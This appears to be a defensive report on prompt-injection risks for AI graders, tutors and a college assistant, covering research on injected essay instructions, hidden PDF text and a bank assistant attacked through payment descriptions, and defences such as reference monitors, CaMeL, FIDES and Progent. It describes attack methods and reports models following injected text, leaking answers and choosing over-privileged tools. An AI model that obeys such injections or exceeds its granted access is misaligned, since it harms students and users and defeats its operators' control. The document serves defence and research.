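Even with the warnings, every grader except Claude stayed above 30% when averaged over the three attack types. The position of a warning may matter. In Qwen3-4B, a warning before the student's answer reduced the model's attention to the injected text by about 55%, compared with 28% and 32% for two warnings placed after the answer. Attention measures how heavily the model weighs each part of its input, so this is a clue about where to put a warning but doesn't show how much the marks would improve.

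PIGuard did much better, catching 94% of the handwritten attacks but only 78% of the false-example attacks. On one set of school science questions, it caught about half. The other guard model in the main comparison caught 96% of the handwritten instructions but only 3% of the false examples. A guard model's score on well-known attacks is therefore a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar ones.

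The results with PIGuard also depend on the generous assumption that someone could remove the injected text perfectly. Li and colleagues gave each flagged answer the mark it had received before the attack. A real school would have only the altered submission, so a teacher would have to mark it by hand or work out which part to remove.

A guard can also wrongly flag honest students. PIGuard made few such mistakes, but half the texts in the handwritten test were attacks. The reported figures imply that it flagged roughly four honest answers in a thousand. If one student in 200 tried this attack, the guard would flag nearly as many honest students as dishonest ones. Teachers should therefore review flagged work themselves and not treat a flag as proof of cheating.

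### A national exam, and a whole class in one session

A smaller experiment on exam essays is less open to the objection about random variation. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) studied whether models could help grade Estonia's school-leaving essays. In one part, they added a sentence demanding top marks to each of 100 ninth-grade essays and had GPT-4.1 grade them on nine criteria. The essays gained an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16.

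The grading prompt had no protection, and the researchers call the exercise unsystematic. They tested one injected sentence on one model from 2025, so the average gain is weak evidence of how a current, defended grader would respond. The exercise does show what could happen if a teacher pasted essays into a model with only the marking criteria. Karjus and colleagues expect that a human checker would probably catch such text, which is likely if the sentence is visible at the end of an essay but less likely if the student has hidden it.

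Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Is Fooled*, describe how a hidden instruction could get past a teacher. A student uploads a document to the course platform, and the teacher downloads it and gives it to a model along with the marking criteria. The teacher sees a normal page, but the model also receives the hidden instruction. They also argue that as a model's grades become more credible, teachers will check them less, especially when they have many to mark.

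Their experiment compared having a model grade each submission in a separate session with uploading the whole class's work to one session. In a shared session, text from one submission remains in the model's input while it grades the others, so an injection could also affect classmates' marks. Separate sessions prevent this with little extra effort. The same reasoning applies to an agent that opens several students' files in one conversation.

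These graders only had to produce a mark and perhaps some comments. If a grading agent can also write to the gradebook, an inflated mark becomes an official record unless something blocks the tool call.

### Hidden text and uninvited work

Whether hidden text has any effect depends partly on how the software turns a file into input for the model. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave six models PDFs with very easy arithmetic questions. Some of the PDFs contained an instruction to choose a particular answer, either in black text or in white text that a person would not see.

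GPT-4o followed the instruction whether it was visible or hidden. DeepSeek-V3 often followed the visible instruction, but the hidden one did not change its answers. The three models that the researchers classed as "thinking" models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) almost always answered correctly despite hidden text. Visible text still misled DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on true-or-false ones. A warning in the user's request protected GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 but not Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had given odd answers even for some unaltered files.

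The experiment used only four short question sheets, so small differences between the models mean little. A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model resisted the hidden text, because the model may never have received it. When the researchers supplied screenshots of two of the files instead of the PDFs, none of the models detected the white text. An operator should therefore find out whether its service extracts a file's text, processes an image of the page, or does both, and test the service with files processed the same way.

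The instruction in those files was a crude order to give a particular answer. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a less conspicuous approach. James Howard gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz and asked for a complete answer sheet. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. One version of the PDF also contained a sixth question, invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts.

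Claude and Codex both solved the hidden sixth question but ignored most of the other hidden material, which included requests to reveal which model they were, produce a cryptographic signature and repeat a line from *The Shining*. Claude noted that the sixth question was not on the printed page and said it had included the answer for completeness. Codex wrote on its answer sheet that notes in the file addressed to AI were content and not instructions, yet it still included the sixth answer.

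Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. Still, it exposes a gap in the usual defences. The sixth question looked like part of the job and contained no instruction to drop rules and no harmful request. Both assistants separated the hidden commands from the quiz but still relied on the file to determine how much work the quiz contained.

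An extra algebra answer does no damage, but an agent with tools could carry out an extra administrative step just as readily. Suppose a student asks the college assistant to complete everything on a project checklist, and a classmate has added a line about moving an advising appointment. Because the line fits the request and looks like the rest of the list, a filter that searches for suspicious wording would miss it. The college could only stop the tool call by checking whether the student had asked to move the appointment.

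Software can check a file for hidden text before a model reads it. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool that found the hidden instructions in all 26 of its synthetic test documents (16 PDFs and 10 web pages). The developers made those documents themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tool would work on the varied files that students upload. The tool also looks only for hidden text, so it would miss an instruction that a classmate adds in plain view to a shared checklist. The student who asks the agent for help may miss it too, because they may not have read the whole file.

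### A stranger's note in a bank customer's chat

The clearest demonstration of one person's text affecting another person's assistant comes from banking. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test of the assistant in the app of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They work for Blue41, the security firm that found the problem and helped fix it, which has an interest in showing the value of its work.

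The testers transferred €0.02 and put their injection in the payment description, which any sender can write. When the recipient later asked the assistant for an overview of recent transactions, it retrieved the payments with their descriptions, and its reply included a fake request to confirm the customer's identity. The message appeared inside the bank's app and could refer to the customer's real transactions, which would make it far more convincing than a fraudulent email.

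Bunq already had safeguards against injection. According to Vissers and Van hamme, a naive attack triggered them, but the more careful text looked like an ordinary payment description when a filter examined it alone. It became dangerous only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and account data. The bank has since made changes, and the firm says the two companies jointly confirmed that these fixed the problem. This was a controlled test, and the account mentions no customer who lost money.

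A classmate's forum post could also carry instructions to the college's assistant. If a student asks what people have said about Friday's deadline, the assistant's search could return the post, and the assistant could then tell the student to sign in again through a link. Students have good reason to trust a message from the college's assistant.

The parallel is imperfect because a college forum usually records who posted what, which may discourage a classmate, while almost anyone can send a bank customer two cents. The Bunq test produced a misleading message, not an unauthorised payment, so it is not direct evidence about tool calls. It does show that an assistant that cannot change anything can still do harm by persuading the user to act. In the college's case, a check on the enrolment tool would not stop a student from typing a password into a false sign-in page.

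### Evidence from education products

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an indirect injection causing an unwanted action in a named education product. Known security failures in the sector have had other causes. According to FortifyData's *Instructure Canvas Breach*, the 2026 breach of Canvas, a learning platform used by thousands of institutions, began with cross-site scripting, a much older kind of web attack.

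The closest to a documented case is an authorised test, from May 2026, of an AI assistant built into an unnamed learning platform. *AI/LMS Security Assessment Case Study* (srkyn, 2026) summarises 16 findings from the test. The tester, who uses the online name srkyn, worked from an ordinary user's account. Content from outside the platform could influence the chat, uploaded and retrieved documents entered the model's input, and an email tool created a risk of phishing and impersonation. The tester stresses that the danger lay in the combination of weaknesses, since each could have been fixed separately.

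Those are the elements of the attack on Bunq, plus an email tool. However, the full report is confidential, and the public summary omits the evidence and the product's name, so outsiders cannot check how serious the findings were or whether the platform has fixed them. The summary is more useful as a list of things to examine than as proof that a particular attack works.

Snyk's automated audit *canvas-bulk-grading* (2026) gives a similar warning about a tool that lets agents grade work in bulk on Canvas. The March 2026 audit rated the tool a medium risk because the agent reads students' submissions and attachments and uses them to decide grades. The audit identified a possible path for an injection but did not demonstrate an attack.

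The absence of a public case is weak evidence that students are safe. An injected instruction can leave a record that looks like a normal request, with the right student signed in and a valid tool call. Unless the college keeps the text the agent read just before the call, a dropped course may look like the student's own mistake. There is also little research on the subject. Maiorano calls defence against indirect injection a critical direction for future work.

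## Choosing the agent's tools, data and accounts

An operator cannot keep every injection away from the model, but by choosing the agent's tools, the data they return and the accounts they run under, it can decide what the agent could read or change if an injection redirects it.

### An inventory of the college assistant

The work starts with a list.

1. Write down every tool the model can call, including any that came with a plug-in and that nobody plans to use.
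2. Write down every source of text that reaches the model, and who can add to it. Saved conversations, free-text notes in records and the descriptions that outside developers write for their tools all count.
3. For each tool, note whose account the software uses to carry out the call. It may be the student's own account or a service account, which belongs to the application and can often reach everyone's data.
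4. For each tool, assume the model has produced the most harmful call that the software would accept, and note the result. The cause doesn't matter, because an honest mistake by the model can drop a course just as an injection can.

Suppose the developers of the college assistant ran the whole first draft under one service account because that was the quickest to set up.

| Tool | Who can write the text it returns | Worst result of a wrong call under the service account |
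|---|---|---|
| Search course pages | Staff, and students who post in forums | The student sees a draft exam; a post redirects the agent |
| Read record | Staff who add notes | The student sees a classmate's grades |
| Open file | Anyone who worked on the file | The student sees someone else's upload; a passage redirects the agent |
| Message staff (accepts any email address) | Nobody | Private data leaves the college under the student's name |
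| Book advising | Students and advisers who add notes | Other students lose their appointments |
| Change enrolment | Nobody | Any student at the college loses a place on a course |

Much of the damage in the last column is possible because the assistant's account has more access than its tools need. For example, the assistant never needs a classmate's grades to help a student.

### The lethal trifecta

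In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gave a name to three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An instruction in the untrusted content can make the agent look up the private data and send it out. One of his examples is a plug-in for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. This single plug-in had all three capabilities because it could read public reports that anyone can file, open private projects, and publish what it found there.

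In the college's first draft, reading records, opening files and sending messages complete the trifecta. Searching course pages can replace opening files as the source of untrusted content, since a classmate can post in a forum. Removing the message tool would not be enough because, as Willison points out, any web request can carry data, including one that loads an image or follows a link the user clicks. The assistant's own reply can leak data if the chat window displays images from outside sites, and so can a course search that sends its queries to an outside search engine.

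| What the college removes | Effect | What students lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records | Protects records, but an uploaded file may also be private | Answers about their own grades and timetable |
| Opening files and searching forums | Breaks the trifecta if only trusted staff can write what remains | Summaries of files and discussions |
| Outside recipients, links, images and searches | Stops data from leaving the college | Very little |

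The third removal offers the best trade-off, and Willison reports that vendors usually fixed flaws of this kind by blocking the route by which data could leave. It doesn't fully protect students from one another, since the staff directory may include teaching assistants who are also students. The college could also split the assistant into two agents, one that reads records and one that opens files, and never let them share a conversation. Students would keep both services but could no longer ask whether a group's plan fits their own timetable.

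The trifecta describes data theft, so breaking it doesn't prevent every harm. An injection that makes the agent drop a student's course needs only untrusted text and a tool that can change enrolments. The trifecta is also based on an attacker outside the chat. When the attacker is the student in the chat, the agent's reply delivers the stolen data directly, and the only protection is to keep the agent from reaching other people's records.

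### Whose record the agent can open

Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024), a post by an engineer who builds such systems for customers, describes the published pattern for this. In its example, a user asks an assistant to search their transactions, and the model fills in every field of the request, including the user's ID number. A user might get the model to use a different ID number by mentioning it.

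How much data an attacker can reach depends on the account the assistant uses. If the assistant passes on the user's own delegated login, the transaction service can refuse to return anyone else's data. If it uses a service account, an attacker can try one number after another and collect everyone's records. The post tells developers with that combination to "take actions now".

The post's remedy is to remove the ID from the fields that the model fills in and have ordinary code add it to the request from the login session. The post also recommends delegated logins, so that the service holding the data can check permissions itself.

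At the college, the tool for reading a record would therefore have no field for a student number, and the records system would reject a request for another student's record even if the assistant's code contained a bug. Microsoft says the pattern stops only this class of attack. An injection could still make the agent drop one of the signed-in student's own courses. The corrected code sample still puts the user's name and age in the model's input, although the search needs neither.

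### Narrow tools, and fewer of them

Session-bound identity is one application of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. Another is replacing general tools with narrow ones. A function that can return only this term's timetable is safer than a tool that runs any database query the model writes, which can do any harm the database permits.

Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026), in *ITAS*, describe agents used in a graduate quantum computing course at Old Dominion University. One agent answers the instructor's questions about how the class is doing. Before the agent runs, ordinary code carries out a fixed set of queries for the chosen lesson and puts the results in the model's input, with pseudonyms in place of names. The agent has no query tool and no access to the list that links pseudonyms to students, so no input can make it run a query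 or look up a name.

The course had five students, and the researchers did not test the system against prompt injection. The system's input included the students' chat messages, so a student's text could still distort what the agent told the instructor. The messages might also identify the students who wrote them, even under pseudonyms.

Tools should also be read-only unless the job requires a change. Some developers leave a powerful tool in the list and tell the model to prefer a weaker one, but Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* that models often ignore the weaker option. They gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broader ones, any of which could do the job. Calls to the narrow tools could fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. They counted how often a model used a broader tool within five turns while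 an untried narrow one was still available.

On education tasks, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6.9% for GPT-5.2 to 65.3% for Qwen3-8B. Across all subjects, GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool only 5 times, but turned to one 35 times after two narrow tools failed. Nobody was attacking these agents, so a brief fault in the timetable service might be enough to make the college assistant use a tool meant for the registrar, if it had one. Instructions in the prompt helped only to a limited extent once tools started to fail.

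*FORTIS* (2026) describes a related habit, in which models chose a broad tool because a request covered several items, even though repeating a narrow call would have worked. Labels are not a dependable fix either. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that developers can already attach hints about a tool's effects, but its search of earlier work found no evaluation of whether agents use them. Giving the agent an account that cannot write to the database is a much more reliable way to prevent changes than labelling a tool "read-only".

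Some jobs require a powerful tool only some of the time. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools a model can see as its standing authority, and argues for showing it a high-risk tool only when the task requires that tool and someone has authorised its use. The college could show the agent the enrolment tool only after the student opens the enrolment page, and only while changes are allowed.

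With these changes, the inventory looks different.

| Tool | Revised design | Worst result that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Search course pages | Internal search of pages the student can already open | A post redirects the agent |
| Read record | Separate functions for timetable, grades and status, with identity from the login | The agent reads more of the student's own record than it needs |
| Open file | Only files attached to this conversation | A passage redirects the agent |
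| Message staff | Only staff on the student's current courses | A false message reaches a lecturer |
| Book advising | Only the student's own appointments | The student loses an appointment |
| Change enrolment | Only the student's own courses, during the change period | The student loses a place on a course |

In most cases, a wrong call can now harm only the signed-in student, but that student could still lose their place, which is serious. Narrower access cannot prevent this while the agent has the enrolment tool, so each call to that tool also needs a check.

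### The price of giving the agent less data

An attacker can't extract data that is neither in the model's input nor available through its tools, but an agent with too little data gives worse answers. Dong and Liebowitz measured both effects in *Minimizing Data Exposure in Higher Education LLM Applications*, using 150 invented students and an advising agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.

In one design, the application sent all seven fields of the student's profile with every question. In the other, the model received only the question and could fetch each field by calling a separate tool. The tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The researchers scored each field that reached the model's provider, with 3 points for a name, email address or student number, 2 for grades or credits, and 1 for major or year of study.

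The average score per student, over two questions, fell from 30 to about 10, mainly because the model never fetched the identifiers. Answer quality, which Claude also rated on a five-point scale, fell from about 5.0 to 3.2. Most of this loss was on the question of whether the student was on track to graduate in four years, where the rating fell from 5.0 to 2.1. On the question of whether to change major, it fell only to 4.2.

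Fetching every academic field for both questions would have scored 12, so the model skipped very little. The researchers suspect that missing fields caused the poor answers, but they have not yet tested this. They suggest a tool that returns a summary, such as "on track for graduation". That looks like the better design, because the college's software would do the calculation and the model would not need the grades or credits. The tools for names and email addresses could be removed. The model did not use them in ordinary use, but an attacker could request them through an injection.

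### A tutor without the answer

Withholding the solution from the tutor seems an equally simple way to prevent answer leakage. Zhao and colleagues gave their tutors the answer to improve the guidance, but they mention other systems that limit what the tutor knows.

Withholding a solution from the model works only if the model can't work it out itself. In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) tested two small open models as tutors on 60 four-step arithmetic problems. The prompts contained no solutions and told the tutors not to give final answers. When a scripted student claimed to be a teacher who needed the answer key, or to want a finished answer checked, the tutors still gave the answer in 67% and 75% of attempts. A larger model would find such problems even easier. Withholding is more useful for information the model can't work out, such as an unpublished mark scheme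 or next week's exam questions.

It also reduces teaching quality. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, trained two small Qwen models to respond to students' maths work. They varied whether the tutor received the correct solution, a flag marking the student's answer as right or wrong, both, or neither. GPT-5 then checked 1,000 replies from each version for factual errors. The table shows the share of replies with no factual errors after each of two training stages, the first on example dialogues and the second on pairs of better and worse replies.

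| Tutor receives | 4B model, first stage | 4B model, second stage | 8B model, first stage | 8B model, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 43% | 33% | 46% | 48% |
| Conversation and flag | 56% | 58% | 56% | 39% |
| Conversation and solution | 49% | 53% | 50% | 52% |
| Conversation, flag and solution | 56% | 56% | 60% | 60% |

Tutors that had only the conversation made more mistakes in nearly every comparison. In three of the four columns, a flag showing whether the student was right helped more on its own than the solution did, so a college could keep the solution in a separate checker and give the tutor only the flag. The flags in this experiment were always reliable, which a real checker's might not be. Students could also use a checker to test guesses, so multiple-choice questions would need a limit on attempts. The results come from small models and measure errors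 in the replies, not what students learned.

Muttineni and colleagues went further and put the problem's solution in a gate that inspects each reply before the student sees it. Separate software breaks the solution into steps, and a ledger records which values and methods the tutor has already shown that student, including in earlier sessions. The gate works out what the student could now derive, and blocks the reply if that includes the final answer or more than half of the steps the student has not yet demonstrated.

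The ledger matters most when a student asks for a worked solution to the same problem with different numbers. When the gate kept no record between sessions, this request gave students the method, and therefore the answer, in 58% of attempts with one tutor and 100% with the other. The ledger reduced these rates to 8% and 18%, and scripted honest students still finished 98% of the problems. All the problems came from six templates, and essays or code would need a different way of representing the steps.

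A teacher might not want to block these requests, since a worked example with other numbers is an ordinary way to explain a method. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) makes leakage depend on authorisation, so the same text can break the rules in one exercise and be good teaching in another. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), Google's specialised tutor LearnLM 2.0 leaked very little and scored highest for teaching style, but did little to raise the rate at which students solved the problems. The paper suggests that it may avoid leaks too strictly to help students who need more direct guidance.

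### What learning platforms hold

The Canvas breach of spring 2026, which was not a prompt injection, showed how much data a learning platform holds about students. According to On EdTech's *A technical deep dive is not a crisis response*, the attackers attached a file with hidden code to a support ticket on 22 April. A support worker at Instructure, the company behind Canvas, opened the ticket three days later, and the code ran in that worker's signed-in session. The attackers used the worker's privileges to copy data between 28 and 30 April. On 7 May they used a second flaw of the same type to put a ransom note on about 300 accounts.

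In a later interview with On EdTech, Instructure's chief architect said the file was uploaded course material rather than a ticket attachment, and that the worker's session had permissions beyond that course. An agent that opens students' files under a service account is in much the same position, because it reads untrusted content while it has access to everyone's data.

Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026), from the US Department of Education, lists the data involved in the Canvas incident as usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages. Instructure had found no evidence that passwords, dates of birth, government identifiers or financial information were exposed. EDUCAUSE's *How Higher Education Is Responding to the Canvas LMS Incident* (2026) quotes Instructure's chief executive as saying that course content and submissions were not compromised.

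The messages may be the most sensitive part of that list, because students write whatever they like in them. The University of Melbourne's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026) reports that the breach involved messages from 2019 to May 2026, and that the university contacted a small number of students whose messages might put them at greater risk of identity theft. The university has told students not to send health or other confidential information through Canvas, and to apply for special consideration through a separate portal. In the UK, the breach affected about 160 universities but apparently did limited damage (Scroxton, 2026, *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage*).

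An agent that can search a student's inbox has access to the same kind of material. The college assistant can send a message to a lecturer without reading old ones, so it should have no tool for reading them. Federal Student Aid gives similar advice about connected products in general, telling institutions to confirm that their integration partners have no unnecessary access to student data.

### Plug-ins that connect agents to Canvas

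Students and staff can also connect an agent to Canvas themselves, using a plug-in and a personal access token. ClawHub's *Canvas LMS*, a security listing for one such plug-in, warns that the token lets the agent read grades, submissions, messages and course files. It advises users to revoke the token when they no longer need it.

Snyk's automated audits also cover Canvas plug-ins other than the bulk-grading tool. Snyk's *canvas-lms* (2026) rated one a medium risk because the agent reads course pages that other people wrote and is expected to act on them. It also warned that the plug-in downloads and runs outside code during installation. Snyk's *canvas* (2026) gave another plug-in the same rating and named discussion posts and submissions as sources of untrusted text. These are a vendor's judgements, again without a demonstrated attack, and the warning about acting on other people's text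 would apply to almost any agent that reads a course forum.

The number of tools is also a concern. PyPI's *Canvas MCP Server* lists 88 tools in one plug-in, and a later description on Glama, a directory of such software, gives a maximum of 128, although the default settings load fewer. A college that installs a package this large has to inventory every loaded tool or switch off those it doesn't need. Socket's *canvas-parent-mcp* describes a smaller package that gives students and parents read-only access, with optional file downloads. This removes the risk of an unwanted change in Canvas, but the agent can still read private data and untrusted text, so the user must make sure it has no way to send anything out.

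### Student-privacy law

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) restricts schools that receive federal education funding from disclosing personal information in student records without consent. Parents give this consent until the student turns 18 or enters college. Schools may share records without consent with staff, and with contractors under the school's control, if they have a legitimate educational interest. Schools must use reasonable methods to limit each person's access to the records covered by that interest. A service account that can open every student's file is hard to reconcile with that duty when the assistant serves only one student at a time.

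The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, and the UK has kept the same rule. Sending a student's full profile with a question about a library deadline is hard to justify under that rule. Dong and Liebowitz point out that if each field has its own tool, the software can log every call, so the college can show which parts of a record the agent read and when.

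## Checking tool calls outside the model and asking a person

Even with narrow tools, an injection can make the college assistant drop one of the signed-in student's own courses. A reference monitor can catch such a call. The monitor is ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses every tool call by fixed rules. The idea goes back to a 1972 study of computer security for the US Air Force. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies that study's three requirements to agents: every action must pass through the monitor, attackers must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

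### One enrolment change allowed, another refused

Suppose again that a student asks to move from the Tuesday statistics seminar to the Thursday one. Before the model reads any course pages, the college's software records that the request authorises one change of statistics group, from Tuesday to Thursday. It might take these details from a short form, or from a separate model that sees only the student's message. The agent then looks up the seminar and produces a call to change the enrolment.

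1. The monitor checks the action. The student asked to switch groups, and the call switches groups.
2. It compares the details. The course and the new group match the request, and the student's identity comes from the login.
3. It applies the college's own rules. The change period is open and the Thursday group has a free place.
4. Every check passes, so the software makes the change.

Suppose a forum post in the search results contains an instruction, and the model's next output is a call to drop chemistry. The monitor blocks the call because the request covers neither dropping a course nor chemistry. It does this without reading the forum post or having to recognise it as an attack. It then returns an error to the model, which can still finish the seminar move.

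Comparing a tool call with the student's request protects the student from instructions in other people's text. It does not stop a student who asks for something forbidden, because the call matches the request. Only a check against the college's own rules can stop a late change based on an invented approval.

### How strict the monitor has to be

Aljumaily and colleagues built four increasingly strict monitors and tested each on 33 variants of harmful tool calls, all of which would have worked if the software had carried them out. The test involved no model and measured only the monitors' code.

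They then ran two small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, as agents. The agents had 12 tools and 13 tasks from office and industrial work, and the material they read contained a fixed set of injections. They tested each combination of model and defence in 156 attack episodes. The last two columns of the table show how often the attacker achieved their goal.

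| Monitor | What it checks | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks that worked, 1.5B model | Attacks that worked, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 33 | 66% | 86% |
| Tool allow-list | Whether the tool is on a list | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | Also the details of the call | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | The same details, with code that withstands disguised values | 6 | 9% | 22% |
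| Task-bound permissions | Whether this task needs this exact action, and whether private data would leave | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

An allow-list does poorly because the attacker often needs the same tool as the user. At the college, it would let the chemistry call through because moving a seminar also requires the enrolment tool. The simple and hardened checks look equally good in the model runs only because the models did not vary the details of the attacker's calls. If an attacker does vary them, the gap between 18 variants and 6 is a better guide to how the two checks compare.

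With the strictest monitor in place, the two models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, almost as often as with no defence. But only 2 and 12 of the 156 attacks succeeded, all in a single task where the agent was allowed to write a report and the injection made the report false.

In ordinary use, the larger model completed 99% of tasks with or without the monitor. The smaller model completed 71% of tasks with the monitor and 50% without it. When unmonitored, the smaller model made unauthorised calls of its own in 40% of the episodes that contained no attack, and adding the monitor blocked such calls. A college would get the same benefit when its agent misunderstands a student.

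The experiment also tested defences inside the prompt: a warning, marks around untrusted text, and a detector. Together they let through 10% of attacks on the smaller model and none on the larger one, compared with 7.7% for the strictest monitor. However, the attack texts were fixed, and rewording them could change what the detector catches but not which actions the monitor permits. Combining the detector and marks with the strictest monitor stopped every attack on both models, but the smaller model then completed only 44% of ordinary tasks.

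The study's design partly explains the near-zero figures. The strictest monitor's permissions matched the definition of an authorised action that the researchers used for scoring, so its rules were complete and correct. A college has to write its own rules and will forget some. The researchers also tested only two small models, on tasks they wrote themselves, none of them from education.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated the effect of forgotten rules, so their figures depend on their assumptions. They assumed a model that always obeys the attacker and tries everything, and they rated the worst action in each episode from 0 to 10. With complete rules, the strictest monitor allowed no severe action and the average harm was 0.69. When each rule had an 80% chance of being present, the average rose to 1.62, and at 40% it rose to 5.32. The safest response is to refuse any call that no rule covers.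 A forgotten rule then causes an honest student's request to fail, which someone will report, instead of leaving a gap that nobody notices.

### CaMeL, FIDES and Progent

A student can ask for almost anything in a chat box, so staff cannot write a rule for every request. Three research systems deal with this differently. Their developers tested all three on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging.

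CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has a model turn the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything else. A separate interpreter runs the program, tags every value with its source and the people who may read it, and checks the tags before each tool call. A forum post can therefore supply a value but not add a step to the program. Because the program can't change in response to what the tools return, CaMeL can't carry out a request such as "do whatever is on our project checklist".

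FIDES relies on taint tracking, which means marking a session or a value as influenced by untrusted text, so that stricter rules apply. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a label for trust and a label for confidentiality. When the agent combines two pieces, the result takes the stricter label:

- trusted combined with untrusted gives untrusted
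- readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), so only people who may read both may read the result.

Suppose only a student and an adviser may read the student's record, and only the student and three classmates may read a project file. Then only the student may read a summary that draws on both. A monitor that applies these labels would block the summary from being sent to the lecturer. It would also block a consequential action, such as an enrolment change, if untrusted text had influenced the decision to take it.

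On its own, this would make the college assistant nearly useless, because one forum post would taint the whole conversation. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables. The planning model sees only a variable's name, and it can pass the variable to a tool or ask a second model, which has no tools, to read the contents. FIDES can limit the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. In the seminar example, the second model might pick a group from the official timetable. At worst, an injected post could make it pick the wrong group, which the monitor would catch by comparing the choice with the request. The session becomes untrusted only if the planning model opens the variable itself.

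With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections worked against an undefended agent and none worked against FIDES with its rules enforced. When FIDES ran without its rules, 21 still worked, so hiding the text was not enough by itself.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tool calls an agent can make but not what it can read. A model drafts rules from the user's request, stating which tools the agent may call and with what inputs, and fixed software blocks all other calls. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the rules, and a program called a solver proves whether the new rules would permit anything the old ones did not. Narrower rules take effect at once, but wider ones need approval. If the assistant opened a checklist where a classmate had added a line about moving an appointment, the original rules would not cover the booking tool, so someone would have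 to approve adding it.

Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test automatically approved every wider rule. Rules drafted from the request alone, with no later changes, cut it to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved harmful tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones, which is a good reason for a college to give its tools distinct names.

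### What the protection costs, and a re-test of Progent

All of these systems can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work.

| System | Source of the limits | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A program written from the request | 84% | 77% |
| FIDES, office tasks | Labels on data, with fixed rules for each tool | 75% | 59% |
| FIDES, banking tasks | The same | 98.8% | 52.5% |
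| Progent, in the re-test | Rules drafted from the request and updated later | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The rows come from different models and conditions, so they do not rank the systems. CaMeL also needed nearly three times as much text in and out of the model, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Many of the failures in banking were deliberate, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules of FIDES are designed to prevent. A college would face the same conflict whenever a student uploads a form and asks the assistant to follow the form's instructions. Other failures came from the model handling variables poorly, and a stronger model reduced them. In the travel tasks, replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised completion from 41% to 68%.

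The figures for Progent come from a June 2026 re-test by Narisetty and colleagues. They were concerned that developers had tested such systems mainly against fixed attack texts, so they added an adaptive attack, which is adjusted to the defence. It targeted the model that proposes changes to Progent's rules, the only part of Progent that a text can sway. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B as the agent and averaged three runs on the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings.

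Without Progent, 25.8% of attacks succeeded. With it, 4.2% of standard attacks succeeded, as did 2.6% of adaptive attacks, which were designed to beat the defence. The researchers attribute the surprisingly lower rate for adaptive attacks to their disguise, which might mislead the rule-writing model but also made the injection less forceful, so the agent followed it less often. The 2.6% figure may therefore owe as much to the attack's weakness as to Progent's effectiveness.

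The test was also limited because no attack worked in the office setting even without Progent, so the comparison depends on the banking and messaging settings. The adaptive attack was a single handmade template, and nobody tried one that reached its goal through calls the rules already permitted. Narisetty and colleagues also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind. Their result still agrees with the Progent developers' own adaptive tests, in which about 0.5% to 4.2% of attacks worked.

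Shi and colleagues reported little loss of useful work when GPT-4o wrote the rules. But in the re-test, where the same small model acted as agent and rule-writer, task completion fell by two-fifths and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. The weaker rule-writer may explain part of the loss. A college that wants to save money with a small model should therefore measure how many legitimate requests the monitor blocks.

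### Six ways to build the limits into the agent

A college assistant does a few known jobs, so its developers may not need a general system such as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six simpler designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with consequences.

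| Pattern | How it works | Possible use at the college | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Opening the right enrolment form | Get the wrong form opened |
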